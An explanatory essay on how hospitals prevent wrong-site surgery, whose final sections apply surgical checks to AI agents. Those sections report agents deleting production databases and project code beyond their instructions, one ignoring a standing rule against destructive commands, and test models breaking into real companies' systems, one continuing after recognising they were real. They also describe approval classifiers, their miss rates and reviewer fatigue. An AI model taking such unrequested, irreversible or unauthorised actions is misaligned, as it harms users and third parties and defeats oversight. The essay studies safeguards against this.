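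British anaesthetists responded with a campaign called "Stop Before You Block". Under it, the anaesthetist and the assistant are meant to pause immediately before the needle goes in and check the side against the site mark and the consent form. Pausing too early is much less useful. They may confirm the correct leg, then spend several minutes positioning the patient, cleaning the skin and finding the nerve on an ultrasound screen. By then, the anaesthetist may have moved to the other leg.

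The campaign's successor, "Prep, Stop, Block", sets the order of the steps. The anaesthetist finishes the preparation, stops to check the side with the assistant, and then gives the injection immediately.

The 38 wrong-site blocks in the English figures do not show whether either campaign worked, because nobody has published the number of blocks given in the same year. If anaesthetists are giving more blocks, the rate of wrong-site blocks could be falling even if the count is stable.

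American guidance takes a similar approach. Pennsylvania's recommendations, reproduced by the Utah Department of Health and Human Services, call for the person performing each procedure, including a nerve block, to lead a separate formal time-out for it. But the team present for a nerve block is still smaller than the one that gathers before the incision, and the surgeon, who may know the case best, is often absent.

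### Clinics, wards and dental chairs

Many invasive procedures take place without an operating room team. A dermatologist may remove a mole with one nurse in the room, and a doctor on a ward at night may put a drain into a patient's chest with whoever is free to help. The assistant may have learned the site from the doctor a minute earlier, in which case they cannot check it independently.

Wrong surgery made up 38 per cent of the sentinel events reported to the Joint Commission from outpatient care in 2024, compared with 8 per cent in hospitals. These shares don't show how much the risk of wrong surgery differs between the two settings, because falls make up more than half of hospital reports and patients who go home the same day have less opportunity to fall. The outpatient figure also represents only about 14 cases.

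Dentists work with small teams, and their errors can be left out of the statistics. Operations on the wrong tooth made up 14 per cent of the Joint Commission's wrong-site cases, or about 12. NHS England stopped counting these errors because it accepted that the available safeguards could not wholly prevent them. The English total therefore understates wrong surgery in the ordinary sense.

Utah hospitals and clinics reported 26 cases of wrong surgery in 2022, and at least two involved dental students. One student misidentified the tooth to be pulled. A supervisor who looks at the tooth and the X-ray before the student begins would provide an independent check, but only if the supervisor doesn't first ask the student which tooth it is.

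Procedures on the wrong patient are also a risk in busy clinics. In *Urology never events in the United Kingdom*, Loyala, Ang and colleagues (2024) found 95 urology-specific never events in England between 2012 and 2022. Eight were cystoscopies (camera examinations of the bladder) performed on the wrong patient. Many patients are awake for this procedure, so asking an open question, such as "What is your name?", could catch the mix-up.

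The researchers also point out that English hospitals often pool their waiting lists, so the surgeon who operates may never have met the patient in the clinic. That surgeon can't catch a mistake in the record by remembering the case. There are no data on how often this contributes to errors, and surgeons who know they have never met the patient may read the notes more carefully.

### Errors after a correct start

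The three steps of the Universal Protocol establish what the surgeon is supposed to do, but they cannot ensure that the surgeon does it once the operation is under way.

In August 2024 a surgeon in Florida set out to remove a 70-year-old man's spleen. According to the state's health department, he removed the liver instead, and the patient died. The department suspended the surgeon's licence by emergency order the following month, alleging that he had the organ labelled as a spleen. Officials issue such orders before a full hearing, so the order's account of how the error happened is only an allegation.

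If the account is correct, even a perfect time-out would not have helped. The team could have had the right patient, consent and planned operation, and agreed on "removal of the spleen". The surgeon would then have misidentified the organ inside the abdomen, where nobody had put a mark. A second surgeon might have caught the mistake if asked to identify the organ before the first surgeon cut its blood supply. The Cleveland Clinic uses an outside radiologist for a similar check in spine surgery.

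In Utah, one surgeon had a "memory slip" at the start of an operation and cut the wrong eye muscle. The state's list of causes also includes a "habit intrusion", in which a person does what they usually do instead of what they intended. A time-out may help by reminding the surgeon of the plan, but its effect can fade. In another Utah case, surgery was delayed after the time-out, a new technician had been left alone, and the technicians changed during the operation.

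Minnesota requires hospitals and surgical centres to investigate every wrong-site and wrong-procedure error. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) covers October 2024 to December 2025, when one patient died and six were seriously injured after procedures on the wrong body part. Six more were seriously injured by wrong procedures. The common causes include poor communication when staff change over during a procedure and failure to allow for a patient's unusual anatomy. A pause before the incision is poorly suited to fixing either problem. But the causes also include "drift" in the time-out, failure to confirm the correct side and failure to check the consent form, so the established checks were often at fault too.

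In urinary tract surgery, a correct mark can stop being useful once the operation begins. Of the 95 urology never events, 38 involved inserting or removing a ureteric stent on the wrong side. This stent is a thin tube that keeps urine flowing from the kidney to the bladder. The surgeon usually reaches the ureters through the bladder, where both openings are in view. The surgeon cannot see a pen mark on the skin through the camera, and the drapes often cover it.

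Loyala and colleagues suggest putting a sticker that shows up on X-rays, such as the kind used for heart monitoring, on the correct side of the body, so that the surgeon can see the side on the screen used to guide the stent. They also propose different coloured tips for left and right stents, to help the surgeon who later removes them. Both ideas put the information where the surgeon is looking when choosing a side, which a skin mark cannot do here. Neither would correct a wrong side copied from the records, and the researchers did not test either idea.

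By one calculation, never events occurred in 0.0013 per cent of urological procedures, or about 0.13 per 10,000. The rate per stent is probably much higher, because the 7.14 million procedures in the calculation include many that cannot be done on the wrong side.

### Does every error mean that someone broke the rules?

NHS England defines a never event as an incident that is "wholly preventable" because strong national safeguards exist and every hospital should have adopted them. Applied to wrong-site surgery, the definition supports a simple argument:

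1. Wrong-site surgery is wholly preventable.
2. The recommended checks are the means of preventing it.
3. So if it happens, somebody did not follow the checks.

Following the checks every time would prevent all wrong-site errors only if the checks never failed when staff followed them. Showing that some check could have caught each past error does not establish this. Any human check with a small failure rate will miss some errors if people perform it millions of times. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 4 million operations take place in a year, that one in 1,000 reaches the time-out with the wrong side in the plan, and that teams who follow every step notice 98 per cent of these. Of the 4,000 wrong plans, 80 would get through even though the teams had followed the rules.

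Real cases also count against the argument, including 31 errors in Pennsylvania that occurred despite a formal time-out. In one spinal case in Utah, the patient named the right side, and the team completed the time-out and prepared that side, but the procedure should have been on the left.

The Utah department nevertheless attributes its cases to failures to follow the Universal Protocol, which its own table only partly supports. Of the 24 contributing factors in the table, 12 come under verification, marking or the time-out. The other 12 come under distraction or "other", and include the memory slip and a biopsy site that was hard to find because it had healed. A better time-out might have caught some of these problems, but they do not all seem to be breaches of the protocol.

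A careful time-out would probably have prevented many of the errors that followed a completed one. But, as in the dispute over Ontario's checklists, blaming every failure on careless use makes it impossible to test whether time-outs work, and gives a hospital no guidance on what to change.

#### The case against the label

In 2021, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which then investigated safety problems in English healthcare, published a report drawing on ten of its own investigations. These covered seven kinds of never event, including a wrong-site nerve block and an operation on the wrong patient. According to NHS England (2024), the investigators found that some of the barriers against these events were neither strong nor systemic, concluded that the events were not wholly preventable, and recommended revising the list of never events.

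NHS England assessed each type of never event against a ranking of safety measures. The most effective measures remove a hazard, replace it with a safer alternative or redesign equipment to make harm difficult. Checklists, training and supervision rank lower because they depend on people behaving as intended, and general advice ranks lowest. NHS England found that preventing wrong-site surgery, wrong implants and objects left inside patients depends mainly on people, which means that under its own definition none of them should be on the never events list.

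Hospitals can't make wrong-site surgery physically impossible. In a knee operation, for example, the other knee is always there, and the scalpel has to be able to cut either one. Hospitals can do more to prevent some other errors, such as giving a patient air instead of oxygen by connecting the tube to the wrong outlet. After NHS England told hospitals to discard most of their air flowmeters and cap unused outlets, recorded misconnections fell from 50 in 2018/19 to 8 in 2022/23.

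NHS England also reported that never events with strong safeguards had become less common, while those with weak safeguards had stayed fairly steady. It inferred that putting an event on the list does not make it rarer. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the definitions have changed repeatedly, and the rate could be falling even with a steady count if surgeons are doing more operations.

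The label may also harm staff. A nurse who did everything the hospital asked can come under scrutiny for an event that officially should have been impossible. If that makes colleagues less willing to report near misses, weak points in the checks become harder to find.

#### The consultation and the defenders

NHS England asked the public and health workers in 2024 what to do with the framework. Its *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* gives 864 responses:

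| Option | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Keep the framework as it is | 8% |
| Abolish it | 18% |
| Keep only events with strong safeguards | 26% |
| Replace it with a system that does not require events to be "wholly preventable" | 48% |

In September 2025 NHS England said it preferred the last option. Its *Never Events framework* findings say that it would spend about six months exploring alternatives, during which hospitals must keep using the existing framework. NHS England's figures for April to June 2026 still use the 2018 list.

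The respondents chose to take part, and the consultation document had already argued for change, so the percentages do not represent the views of NHS staff in general. By then, the investigators' successor body wanted to abolish the framework, arguing that some events may not be wholly preventable even with strong safeguards.

Defenders of the never events list are mainly concerned about accountability. In its *Never events framework consultation* (2024), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers argues against removing errors from the list merely because they can occur despite every known safeguard. Most safeguards in medicine depend on people, so a list without such errors would leave out the area where hospitals have most work to do. The association also fears that, without a formal framework, the health service would become defensive and less open about its mistakes.

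The association's members represent injured patients, and it notes that a new procedure for smaller negligence claims uses never events to decide which cases qualify for the quickest route. The association therefore has an interest in keeping the category, though injured patients also benefit from quicker settlements. It does not defend the phrase "wholly preventable" for surgery. It would prefer to reserve that description for events with strong safeguards and put the rest on a second list of "serious, largely preventable" events. Joint Commission and National Quality Forum (2026) already describe the events on the American list as "serious and largely preventable".

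Loyala and colleagues cite an estimate by the Care Quality Commission, England's hospital inspectorate, and write that 96 per cent of never events should have been preventable by ordinary human actions. The lawyers' association cites the same estimate but writes that only 4 per cent can be solved by purely technical means. The first wording suggests that staff are failing, while the second suggests that they have little to rely on besides their own attention.

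The lawyers are right that hospitals should have to report and investigate wrong surgery, but that duty does not depend on calling such errors wholly preventable. NHS England says hospitals would have to record these incidents through other channels even without the label. The public could lose the regular count by type and by hospital, so any replacement should keep publishing it.

### Reminders and forcing functions

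The ranking of safety measures suggests that hospitals should rely less on telling staff to be careful and more on forcing functions. Training may help staff who don't know how to do a time-out, but it does little for a surgeon who knows the rule and is distracted by a case in the next room, as the surgeon in Utah was.

Some hospitals use measures that fall between a reminder and a forcing function. Under Minnesota's procedure, staff cover the instrument stand with a towel printed with "TimeOut". Anyone can lift the towel, so it doesn't prevent the surgeon from starting, but it makes the time-out harder to forget. It also gives a technician who is reluctant to challenge the surgeon something to point to.

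A paperwork deadline can act as a forcing function much earlier. The Joint Commission's improvement centre lists cancelling the operation if the paperwork is not complete 24 hours beforehand. This gives surgeons' offices a strong reason to send records on time, and gives staff a day rather than a few minutes to find a conflict. But it also delays treatment for patients whose paperwork is late through no fault of their own, and complete paperwork can still be wrong.

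*Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* describes a device that withholds scalpel blades. Staff scan the patient's wristband and link it to a sealed kit of blades, packaged in lavender for the left side, rose for the right and grey for neither. Any staff member can register a "No Go", which is meant to block the operation until the team resolves the problem.

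The 17 No Gos in 487 operations give little evidence about the effect of withholding the blade. Nurses in the pre-operative area registered nine of them and clinic schedulers three, all before the patient reached the operating room. Circulating nurses registered four and a surgeon one. Withholding the blade could therefore have been the final barrier in at most five cases, and even in those a nurse had usually noticed the problem without it. Staff seem to have caught most of the problems earlier, by comparing records.

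In one of the near misses, the recording helped a patient catch an error in the consent form. On the recording, the surgeon described a spinal fusion, which joins vertebrae together, but the form was for the removal of a disc. The patient noticed the mismatch while listening, and staff corrected the form before surgery.

The study also shows why a forcing function may be weaker than expected. In 16 of the 17 cases, the surgeon either corrected the information or overrode the warning, but the researchers do not give separate figures for the two. Surgeons need to be able to override a false alarm, especially when a patient is bleeding, but if overriding is easy, the device becomes another reminder. Operating rooms also have other scalpels, so the system works only if nobody hands the surgeon one of those.

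Barcodes have a narrower use. Scanning a wristband can confirm that the patient on the table is the one on the list, but only 17 of the 166 English events, about 10 per cent, were procedures meant for another patient. The scan cannot confirm that the surgeon is about to operate on the correct knee. Barcodes could help more with implants, which come in labelled packages, because software could compare the label with the surgical plan before anyone opened the package. The English figures include 50 wrong implants, of which 14 were for knees and 9 were lenses.

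Software could compare the consent form with the operating list without errors from fatigue, but it would miss a wrong side that appeared in both, as a nurse would. A system that monitored audio of the time-out could detect whether the team had said the required words, and perhaps who was missing, but not whether anyone had looked at the surgical site.

Hospitals can reduce the risk of wrong-site errors by blocking the first irreversible step, which is often a needle insertion rather than an incision, until staff confirm the site. For example, an assistant can hold the block needle until the anaesthetist has read out the side from the consent form, which requires no new technology. For internal organs, the equivalent would be to have a second person agree on what the surgeon is about to clamp or remove, at least when bleeding or unusual anatomy makes it hard to see.

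## What AI agents could borrow for checks before they act

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by editing files, issuing refunds or deleting records. It can take a permitted kind of action on the wrong account, database, file or machine, much like a surgeon operating on the wrong site or patient. It can also do something other than what the user asked, such as deleting files it should have archived, which is like performing the wrong procedure.

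The user's instruction serves the same purpose for an agent as the patient's consent does in surgery. The agent's permissions are a poor substitute, because an agent allowed to delete anything in a folder can delete the wrong file without breaking any of the software's rules, just as a surgeon's licence allows operations on either knee. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also concludes that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task.

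A user's instruction is only partly like a patient's consent. A patient agrees to surgery on her own body, but a user may tell an agent to change data that belongs to customers or colleagues. The agent can therefore follow the instruction and still wrong someone. Checks borrowed from surgery address only differences between what the user asked for and what the agent does.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 76, the model pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. At least part of the damage was permanent in 40 per cent of the cases where the outcome was known. Because people post about accidents and not routine use, these reports show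 how agents mishandle files but not how often.

### Real systems mistaken for test systems

In April 2026 Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent ran into a problem with credentials while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. In response, it deleted a storage volume, assuming this would affect only staging. The volume held the production data that customers relied on, as well as the backups.

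Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reproduces the agent's later explanation that it had guessed and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. If so, it took the wrong action on the wrong target. A model generates an explanation of its own mistake after the event, so the explanation is weak evidence of the cause, but this one fits the rest of the account.

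The founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs reports Crane's complaint that the hosting company let a single request erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Reports of the damage differ. Jacobs wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old, while Financial Express says Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, gives a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote in his post only that 30 hours had passed without an answer about recovery.

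A Russian report from July 2026 describes a more clear-cut case of acting on the wrong target. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) writes that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for the test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

Fortune (2025) reported that, in an earlier case, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This account relies on social media posts by the agent's user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin.

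The most serious mix-ups happened during safety testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which the error led to a break-in.

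| Model | What it mistook for part of the exercise | What it did when signs of the mistake appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the systems were real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public registry from which programmers download Python software | Considered that the registry might be real, then reasoned its way back to the simulation |
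| An internal research model | An unrelated company's internet application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The shared company name resembles a mix-up between two patients with similar names. But the deeper problem was that the prompt, the equivalent of the consent form, was wrong about where the models were. Comparing each action with the prompt would have reinforced the mistake. To catch it, someone had to test whether the machines could reach the internet, just as someone has to check a faulty surgical booking against an independent source.

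Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. It calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That reading is convenient for Anthropic, which made the models, and it fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model continued after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic also warns against drawing conclusions about newer models from three uncontrolled incidents.

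### Deleting an old test database

Suppose a developer tells an agent, "Delete the old test database." Her company has two databases with "test" in their names. Last spring a colleague moved the online shop's orders into the older one as a temporary measure, and nobody renamed it. An agent that relied on the name would delete real customers' orders.

The written instruction comes first. The agent lists both databases and asks which one she means, without suggesting an answer. She picks the older one, and the agent records the instruction: delete database 4471, named "orders-test", in the testing account, and nothing else. The agent leaves the choice to her because if it picked a database and she typed "yes", the record would contain the agent's guess with her approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "cancel my job", chose the job with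 the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's.

The agent then checks the target against a source it did not use to find it. If it took the number 4471 from a settings file, a second copy of that file would repeat any error, just as a consent form prepared from the operating list would repeat the list's errors. The database server's log is a better source, and in this case it shows that the online shop connected two minutes ago.

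The equivalent of the site mark is a label that the database's owner sets and the agent cannot change. It would be safer for the label to permit deletion than to forbid it, because an agent could delete a live database if the owner forgot to add a "do not delete" label. If agents could delete only databases labelled for deletion, a missing label would stop them, as missing initials should stop a surgeon.

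As the equivalent of a surgical time-out, a separate program rereads the target's number, name, account and last use from the server immediately before the deletion and compares them with the written instruction. If a person has to approve the step, she should see those details instead of a line of code, and her approval should cover only that deletion. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) develops the idea of tying an approval to an exact effect.

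The recent connection does not fit an "old test database", so the agent stops and reports the conflict to the developer. It should not proceed even though the name, the account and the instruction all agree and only the log differs. It also should not look for another way to free the space. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal, which is useful when a download fails but dangerous when the agent may have the wrong target.

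Once the developer has moved the orders elsewhere, she gives the instruction again, and this time every check passes. After the deletion, a program compares the lists of databases from before and after, and checks the difference against the instruction. Only number 4471 should be missing, and the shop should still be taking orders. In surgery such a comparison comes too late to undo the harm, but the company can restore a wrongly deleted database if it keeps deleted databases for 30 days before erasing them permanently.

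### What products and research already include

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has several of these steps. It used to ask a person for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would replace most of these requests on several plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that auto mode is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

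In auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project need no review. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to a classifier, a separate language model that can block them. It first gives a quick yes or no, and if that answer is to block, it reasons through the case before deciding. It checks whether the user authorised the particular action, not just whether the action would help with the user's goal.

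Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8 and 30 per cent. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo any damage. Agents noticed and reversed the harm in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less. The researchers designed the tests as well as the system, and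 11 tasks is a small sample.

The last column of the table separates published proposals from inferences drawn from surgery, which remain untested on agents.

| Surgical check | Nearest existing measure | What surgery suggests adding |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Anthropic's classifier compares the action with the user's words | A written record of action and target, with the target chosen by the user |
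| Verification | The classifier sees a code repository's current status before a command that could discard work (Anthropic) | A lookup from a second source before any irreversible action |
| Site marking | Users can set rules that forbid certain actions (Anthropic) or protect certain files (Zhong and colleagues) | A label that permits deletion, so that a missing label stops the agent |
| Time-out | Approval covers one exact effect (*Approve What, Exactly?*) | Reading the identifiers afresh and comparing them with the written instruction |
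| Halt on disagreement | Claude Code returns to manual approval after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session (Anthropic) | A halt at the first mismatch about the target |
| Sign out | The user reviews all changes before they take effect (Zhong and colleagues) | An automatic comparison of the result with the instruction |

### Does the argument from surgery carry over?

The case for borrowing these checks depends on five premises:

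1. The instruction is specific enough to check an action against.
2. The checker is independent of the agent.
3. The checker pays attention.
4. The checks are affordable at thousands of actions a day.
5. The dangerous step is recognisable before it happens.

#### Vague instructions

Instructions to agents, such as "clean up" a project or "fix" a page, are often less specific than a surgical consent form, which names a procedure and a site. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a way to correct this without making the classifier worse in other ways.

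Users cannot specify every step of a long task, and they use an agent so that they don't have to. They need to be specific only about the steps they could not undo, and the agent can ask when it reaches one. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. They found that 57 per cent wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 per cent wanted it to pause before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

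When the authorisation is in writing, some models can apply it very accurately. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on scenarios that kept the operation fixed and changed only the evidence of permission. A refund might be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once somebody had revoked it. A reviewer that always approved or always refused would get half the cases wrong. Two of the eight systems judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It was a filter for harmful content, and the wording of a refund doesn't show whether anyone authorised it.

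The first premise therefore holds where somebody has written down who may do what, but in everyday use it mostly fails unless the agent stops to ask.

#### Can a model check itself?

Asking an agent to review its own plan is easy, but the plan and the review may share a false assumption. PocketOS's agent had a standing rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. It deleted the database anyway, then quoted the rule in its explanation.

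None of these studies compared a model checking its own plan with a separate model checking it. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's comments or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added the comments and results, the classifier did worse on actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing influenced the classifier's decision, much as a nurse who has just heard the surgeon say "left knee" may doubt her own memory. But a longer transcript is also harder to read, and because Anthropic added the comments and results together, the test does not show which of the two made the classifier worse.

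A version of the checker given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed even fewer dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A checker needs the user's instructions to tell whether an action was authorized, just as a surgical team needs the consent form to confirm which procedure the patient agreed to.

A separate checker may make the same mistakes as the agent, because it is also a language model trained on much the same text. It may also be given the same faulty instruction. In Anthropic's security tests, a second model given the same prompt would also have had good reason to treat the real companies as simulated. An extra checker then adds little, just as several people reading the same operating list can all miss an error in it.

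The YoloFS results suggest that the source of information may matter more than who checks it. The agents reviewed their own work and still caught most of the hidden damage, because they saw a list of changed files that they had not compiled themselves. For a database, an ordinary program can compare the number in the instruction with the number the server reports. The program doesn't rely on a language model's assumptions, but it cannot detect whether the user named the right database. Combining fresh information with a separate checker seems best, but this too is an inference from surgery.

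#### Approval prompts and attention

People accept almost every approval prompt. Anthropic's engineers first reported an acceptance rate of 93 per cent in Claude Code, and the August announcement gives 97 per cent. Accepting that many would be reasonable if nearly all the actions were harmless, so the rates alone cannot show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after more than 50 prompts, which looks like the habitual checking that also weakens surgical time-outs. But the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked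 fastest from the start. They were also working on a test project, with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier outperforms people.

The same study suggests that users will rarely catch what the software misses. The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the two checks were not independent.

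In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61 per cent did the same. The figure was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43 per cent among those who didn't, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. More awareness training does not look promising for these developers, just as it does not for surgeons who already know the time-out rule.

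*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people would pay attention if they saw fewer prompts. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task.

| How the assistant got permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved deleting an old work timesheet when asked |
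|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 12 of 34 |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 10.0 | 54% | 16 of 44 |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 17 of 29 |

The model in the second group referred all 7 unrequested actions to the user, so it removed only prompts for harmless steps. People in that group still blocked no more of these actions than people who saw every prompt. People with standing rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

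Yan's study has limits as a test of fatigue. It took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A user might have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the group with standing rules. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports a more hopeful result from a simulation, in which fewer prompts helped if the remaining ones were those that mattered. However, the simulation had to rely on an assumption about how quickly people tire.

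The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as how often it appears. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval designs and found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the gap does not measure how carefully users review each one. It does show that the same users will reject a proposal when they are given something they can judge.

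Surgical checks suggest that the person approving an action should have to state its target. Crane complained that his hosting company did not even require him to type "DELETE". Typing that word confirms the action but not the target. Typing the database's name from one's own notes would be better, since it is hard to do without checking the name. People would put up with this a few times a week but not a hundred times a day, so software has to handle the other checks. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given how its testers performed, this advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare and the reviewer takes time over them.

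#### Thousands of actions a day

A surgical team can spend a minute on a time-out because it does only a few operations a day. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, approving 5,000 actions would take about 11 hours.

Most actions do not need any check. Reading a file is harmless unless it contains a secret, and a programmer can usually reverse an edit to a project. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, the designs that tied approval to an exact effect completed all 97 harmless test tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the study measured how often prompts appeared, but not whether people would have read them.

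False alarms take up time and teach people to ignore warnings. Suppose a classifier checks 5,000 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block about 20 harmless actions and at most one dangerous one. If a person reviewed every block, at least 20 in 21 would be false alarms, and the reviewer would soon learn to override them, like a surgeon who assumes that a missing mark has washed off. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds a safer method.

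Adding another checker can make this worse. In a second test of 1,215 requests, Jing and colleagues found that the best reviewer wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the wrong approval but blocked 171 of the 767 legitimate requests. With one review format, a smaller model gave no readable answer in about three-quarters of cases, and each failure stopped the action without a judgement. Counting blocked actions as successes would therefore overrate this reviewer.

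The burden is acceptable if the full set of checks applies only to actions that are hard to reverse, and if whoever runs them counts both the errors and the legitimate work the checks stop.

#### Recognising the dangerous step

Everyone in an operating room knows to pause before the incision, but an agent's irreversible step can look like any other. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking command to run an installation script. Approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A rule to pause before dangerous actions will not help if neither the agent nor the user can recognise them.

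This is the weakest of the five premises, but the checks can partly work without it. A protection label is enforced at the database for any command, regardless of what the agent thinks the command means. If PocketOS's hosting company had required a separate confirmation to erase a volume with live data, the agent's guess about staging would have mattered much less. Such a requirement is a forcing function that, unlike a technician holding back the scalpel, does not depend on a junior colleague's courage.

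Staging also removes the need to spot the danger in advance, because someone can notice the problem before the change is kept. An agent can often change files and look at the result before deciding whether to keep it, which a surgeon cannot do with an amputation. Staging does not work once a payment, an email or a password has reached a stranger, so the agent has to check the recipient before sending any of these.
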